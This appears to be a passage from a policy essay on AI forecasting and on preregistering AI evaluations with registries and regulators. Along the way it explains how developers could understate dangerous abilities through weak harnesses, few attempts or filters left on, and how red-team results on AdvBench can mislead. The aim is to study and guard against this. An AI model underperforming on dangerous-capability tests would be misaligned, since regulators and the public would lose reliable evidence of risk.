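Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the Riemann proof answers the complaint about cherry-picking because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other problem. With earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI had solved famous problems that happened to suit it. His argument is a good reply to the suspicion that someone chose the problem after seeing the solution, but it doesn't establish a success rate on problems named in advance,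 because people had named others too, including P versus NP, which remains open.

Informal naming is also a poor substitute for a written record. Häggström meant to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as an early example of someone naming the Riemann hypothesis, but when he looked it up, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP.

### Questions, rules and insiders

The choice of questions can affect how accurate forecasters look. The 421 people in the 2025 survey predicted most of the AI test results well, but they expected three AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. A writer could use this one survey to argue that forecasters were accurate, too cautious or too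 excited. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after most of the results were in, so the claim that "almost everyone" underestimated AI deserves some caution, although Todd includes personal misses and forecasts that were right.

A badly chosen resolution rule can measure the wrong thing. LEAP's Millennium question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, which can't happen until two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that this rule made a qualifying solution by 2027 almost impossible, so he gave it a 2% chance. He will get a nearly perfect score, even though AI helped to solve two of the problems in 2026.

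Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off". If Todd was answering the panel's question, the forecast will score about 0.005, which is excellent. People who doubted AI may score well even on the 2030 forecasts. The institute took seven years to recognise the solution of the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would put recognition of the 2026 proofs in 2033. A question about when Lean would accept a proof of an agreed statement would have measured AI's ability much more directly.

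The Metaculus question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has the same difficulty. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The Riemann proof may never count because Alpöge supplied the initial strategy.

Vague words cause more heated disputes. In 2025, traders on the betting site Polymarket staked over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June, Zelensky wore a dark jacket and matching trousers to a NATO summit, and several news outlets called the outfit a suit. The market's rule relied on "a consensus of credible reporting" but didn't define a suit. Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on such disputes, and they decided the answer was no. Many traders were furious, partly because voters could also bet on the result.

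"AI solved the problem" is at least as open to argument as "wore a suit". LEAP tries to define substantial help by asking whether five mathematicians would agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. Mayland still expected forecasters to interpret the phrase differently, and warned that a badly defined question can lead to "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". The organisers themselves misread a question that asked LEAP's members to predict other panellists' judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers as something else and had to correct its report, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

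Some forecasters can influence the outcome or already know it. Mayland based his 40% forecast for 2030 largely on a remark by Demis Hassabis in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Hassabis could decide how much computing power to devote to making that happen. Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, dates the completed Riemann result to 16 November 2026, four days before the announcement. Anyone who knew about the result before it was announced could easily have beaten the public forecasters without any skill at forecasting.

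A company can also remove the thing being forecast. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could persuade people of harmful things. OpenAI dropped that category from its safety framework in April, so the organisers had to void the question.

### A baseline for each problem

Combining forecasts with a registered challenge would avoid several of these difficulties. The problem setter has already fixed the list of problems, the budget and the grading rule, so forecasters would only have to estimate each problem's chance of being solved. The setter should exclude forecasters who work for an entrant, ask sceptics and enthusiasts separately, and publish the forecasts before the run.

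Readers could then compare the score with the forecasts. Suppose a system solves 6 of 10 problems. If forecasters had given each problem a 60% chance of being solved, they would have expected six solutions. If they had given each a 5% chance, they would have expected one at most, and the odds against six or more would be several hundred thousand to one if the problems were independent. In the second case, readers should conclude that the forecasters had badly misjudged the system or the problems.

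Before the June test, First Proof's contributors recorded how hard their problems seemed, but a description such as "several days" can't be scored as a forecast. It would take a few minutes to also ask them for the probability of an AI solving each problem.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that hiring superforecasters for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, but argues that AI forecasters now match the best people on traditional questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no statistically significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. A problem setter could therefore get a machine forecast for every problem on a list of 40 at little cost.

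Machine forecasts of mathematical breakthroughs still need checking against human ones. Mowshowitz describes a test in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Sealed problems are also hard to forecast, because forecasters can't judge problems they haven't seen. Showing the text to an AI forecaster may mean sending it to a company whose AI is being tested. The setter could show the problems to a few people under a confidentiality agreement, or reveal only the field and the length of the known proof and accept less precise forecasts.

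Even when a forecast is registered in advance, readers still need to know how many attempts failed. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano agreed to concede after one credible public announcement that an AI had earned a gold-medal score. Those terms ignored models that failed, so a school choosing an AI tutor couldn't learn from the result how often such models solve Olympiad problems.

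## What regulators and public evaluators could require

A school choosing an AI tutor can't make the developer report its failures, but a government has more leverage because it can pass laws, run its own tests and refuse to buy. Whether a government could require preregistration depends partly on the type of claim.

A company gains from a high score when it advertises a useful ability, such as fixing software, but from a low score when it assures a regulator that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. It can get a low score by giving the model one attempt with a poor harness, or by testing it only with its safety filters on. It may not do this deliberately, since a rushed or unskilled tester will get much the same result.

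| | Claim that a model has a useful ability | Claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Score that suits the company | High | Low |
| How selection produces it | Many attempts, the best harness, easy problems | Few attempts, a weak harness, safety filters left on |
| What the registration should set | Upper limits on attempts, spending and human help | Lower limits on attempts, spending and the testers' skill |
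| Score to publish | The average | The average and the highest |

The best of many scores exaggerates the performance an ordinary customer will get. But an attacker can keep trying, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single dangerous answer can do serious harm.

Some AI abilities are both useful and dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, which can help security teams and criminals alike. A developer could truthfully report a high score for such an ability to customers and a low one to a regulator by using a different test for each. If one public body held the registrations for both tests, its staff would notice the mismatch.

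### What the existing proposals ask for

STREAM is a checklist for the reports that developers publish about new models. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. One item reads, "Does the report give 'falsification' conditions for its conclusions, and state whether pre-registered?" At a minimum, the developer must say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered this beforehand, "either as a public statement, or as shared with a credible third party".

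In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. These include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks and raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. The example is a clear commitment, but the STREAM item itself requires less. Read literally, it gives full credit to a developer that admits it registered nothing, because STREAM grades the reporting and not the test.

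*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None of the three gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. The companies wrote these reports before the STREAM reporting standard came out, so they weren't ignoring it.

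The same comparison shows that a test's format can hide an ability. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, but a company that wanted to play down a model's progress could deliberately choose the easier format. STREAM therefore also asks developers to explain any change to a standard test and to describe the prompts, tools and safeguards they used.

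*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database of about 102,000 scores from 5,816 models. Under the paper's checklist, evaluators should "publicly register or commit a protocol with hypotheses, methods, and decision criteria" before running a test. The database has a field for a link to a registration, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This count covers benchmarks rather than developers, and it may have missed some registrations because the database draws mostly on existing records that may not mention them. A developer that leaves the field blank faces no penalty, since the database shows readers what is missing but gives no grades.

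A government buyer has good reason to want those details. In the database, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the same set of mathematics problems range from 84.7% to 98.9%.

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, wants companies to register the "harm categories, target detectable rates, sampling strategy, and decision criteria" for these tests before they decide whether to release a model. That deadline is too late, because a company could see the results first and then register a convenient threshold.

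The detectable rate matters because a result with no harmful responses may mean very little. The table applies the formula for repeated attempts, (1 − p)^n, to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. Here p is the rate of harmful responses.

| True rate of harmful responses | Chance that 520 prompts produce none | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
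| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

A run on AdvBench with no failures is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Evaluators need even more prompts if many of them are variations on a few templates, as they often are.

Skilled attackers can provide better evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a team would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If it would also break 85% of acceptable models, those odds fall by only a third. To estimate the 90% figure, the team has to try its methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A rule against weak testing should start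 with this check, because a team that can't bring out a known ability in one model should not certify that another model lacks it.

Kaur doesn't count how many companies register their tests, but a preliminary review of nine company documents suggests that few report even the basics. Only one result in the nine documents included the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a full preregistration procedure. Evaluators send their plan "to a time-stamped repository" before the main data collection and explain any departure from it in their final report. Two of the authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models. Their involvement doesn't make the protocol EU policy, but the office has people who could write a rule requiring preregistration.

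### Who could make it a rule

| | Could it require a registry? | Could it run sealed tests? | Could it punish omission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Probably, for tests of serious risks | Yes | Yes, with large fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only for companies that agree | Yes, if the company agrees | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Only for companies that agree | Yes, if the company agrees | No |
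| California's 2025 transparency law | No | No | Partly |
| Consumer and securities regulators | Perhaps, in a settlement with one company | No | If the omission makes a claim misleading |
| A government buyer | Yes, for its own suppliers | Yes | Yes, by rejecting the bid |

The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A technical standard could make preregistration part of such a protocol, although the Act doesn't mention it. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. Developers that refuse access or supply incomplete information risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

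The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, already comes close to registration. Companies that sign it write down their risk thresholds in advance and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. The office can therefore tell whether a company moved a threshold after a bad result, but the public often can't, because the code doesn't require companies to publish the full report. The relevant chapter covers only large-scale risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company that exaggerated its model's mathematical ability wouldn't break it.

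The UK AI Security Institute was set up without statutory powers and tests models by agreement with their developers. It can run sealed tests and keep a company's predictions on file, but it can't force a company to take part. It could still register its own tests without any new law, and publish how many versions of each model it examined. Public institutes already advise other evaluators, for example in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), and that advice would be more credible if the institutes followed a strict version of it themselves.

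The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which recent official notices call CAISSI, is in a similar position. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but doesn't enforce them. In January 2026 NIST published draft advice on benchmark tests, partly to help buyers of AI systems. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked in November for comments on a second draft, about measuring how much a model improves people's performance at a task.

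NIST has also begun to run sealed tests. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them on hidden data and posts the scores online. The first tasks involve quantum dots, genomics and video. The programme could easily add a registry, but a developer that expects a poor score can decline to take part.

The federal government's voluntary framework for testing AI models is much less open. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages of records that the government did release, and argues that the framework amounts to secret regulation. An agency could hold registrations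 under such a framework, but outsiders couldn't check whether a company had kept to them.

Preregistration already has some backing in US federal policy. The health department's revised scientific integrity policy supports registering study protocols and reporting null results (HHS, 2026).

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might not break the law by leaving out a test it had abandoned halfway. The federal government may also try to overturn the law, since in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice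 Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Consumer regulators deal more often with exaggerated claims about ability. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found it only 53% accurate on general writing. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its software's severe error rate was below 1 per 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such rate. Such a settlement could also require the company to register its next test.

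Securities regulators protect investors from false claims about AI products. In April 2025, US authorities charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that the app completed more than 90% of purchases automatically when the true figure was effectively zero. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had made the purchases by hand.

These laws only partly cover cherry-picking. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that an omission violates the main provision against misleading investors only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. A company that publishes ten correct proofs and no success rate may therefore be safe, while one that advertises a 45% success rate and hides half of its failures probably isn't. British consumer law explicitly covers misleading omissions, and the regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover,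 but only for how it treats consumers.

A government buyer can avoid most of these difficulties, because it can make registration a condition of the contract.

### A claim to a government buyer

Suppose a company tells a government department that its AI system can fix at least 60% of the routine bugs in the department's software, without human help and for no more than $20 each. The department could test the claim as follows.

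1. The company files the claim with a registry at a standards agency, together with the exact system and rules. The agency is independent of the department, because officials who have promoted a purchase may also want to bury a bad result.
2. The department's engineers list 1,500 bugs that they have fixed but whose repairs they haven't published. They remove any they worked on with the company's own coding assistant, since the company may have kept the text. The registry then draws 200 at random.
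3. A laboratory chosen by the registry runs the system once on each bug. Hidden software tests check the repairs. Engineers also review a sample of the successful ones, mixed with human repairs, without knowing who wrote which.
4. The laboratory sends all 200 outcomes to the registry, which publishes them within 30 days.

The registration also defines what each score means. The department accepts the claim if the score is 132 or more out of 200, rejects it if the score is 108 or fewer, and treats anything in between as inconclusive. A system with a true success rate just below 60% would reach 132 by luck about 5% of the time, while one with a true rate of 70% would reach it about 90% of the time. At $20 per bug, the computation would cost at most $4,000, though the engineers' time would cost more.

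SecureBio already works on terms that would suit the laboratory. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't tune a model to particular tasks, and it forbids them from training on its tests. When publication is appropriate, it releases its own report alongside the company's.

The company can't withhold the results, because it never controls them. It can withdraw before the laboratory opens the problems, but the registry records the withdrawal. If it cuts off access during the test, every untried bug counts as a failure. The company may try again later with new bugs, and the registry records the number of attempts. That number matters because a system with a success rate just below 60% would have about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

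Private tests remain a weak point, so the contract could require the company to declare any it had run on similar bugs and to certify that the declaration was complete. In the United States, a supplier that lies about something important to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

The department might also want to know that the system won't leak passwords into its code. The registration then has to set a minimum number of trials. If the company promises a leak rate below 1 in 1,000, the laboratory needs about 3,000 trials without a leak, so the 200 bugs are far too few.

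### Cost, delay, secrets and capture

Small companies might struggle to pay for laboratories and expert graders. A government can limit the burden by requiring registration only for figures that support a large contract or a safety decision, and by paying for the registry. Tests for rare dangers will stay expensive, because shorter tests can't rule those dangers out.

Registration can also slow people down. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers reported that preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, though they recommended it overall. A registry can keep the delay short if it only dates the plan and doesn't have to approve it. For dangerous abilities, some delay is desirable. STREAM asks companies to say how long their safety teams had to consider the results before release, because some teams in the past had only days.

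Companies that object that a registration would reveal trade secrets can file a hash of the sensitive parts, or show them to a government institute that publicly confirms what it has seen. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind evaluations. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes them as tests in cryptographically secure environments. Such an environment could let an evaluator run hidden questions on a private model without the evaluator revealing the questions or the company handing over the model. But some details of tests for biological weapons should never become public, so outsiders will have to trust the institute about those.

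If a model changes every week, a registration tied to one version becomes useless within days. The company could instead register the procedure once and add each new version to the record. In the example above, the department could try every major update on 50 new bugs and repeat the full test if the system fixed 29 or fewer. This check would trigger a full test about 5% of the time if the system still fixed 70% of bugs and about 90% of the time if its rate had dropped to 50%, but it would often miss smaller declines.

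Large companies might welcome a complicated rule that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and they can send more people to the committees that write it. They could also influence the choice of problems. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) covers a test meant to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. Its maker, Scale AI, sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought nearly half of the company in 2025. A regulator should have people without such ties choose at least some of the problems, although the ties don't show that this test is biased. *Reproducibility* argues that unreliable research makes regulatory capture easier, since officials who can't judge a company's claims have to rely on the company. A simple public registry would reduce that dependence, if small firms could use it without hiring a lawyer.

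Compulsory reporting could also discourage testing. If a company must publish every result about dangerous abilities, its lawyers may advise it not to test for them. A rule that covers only the tests a company chooses to run would let it avoid reporting by not testing, so the regulator also has to specify a minimum set of tests for dangerous abilities.
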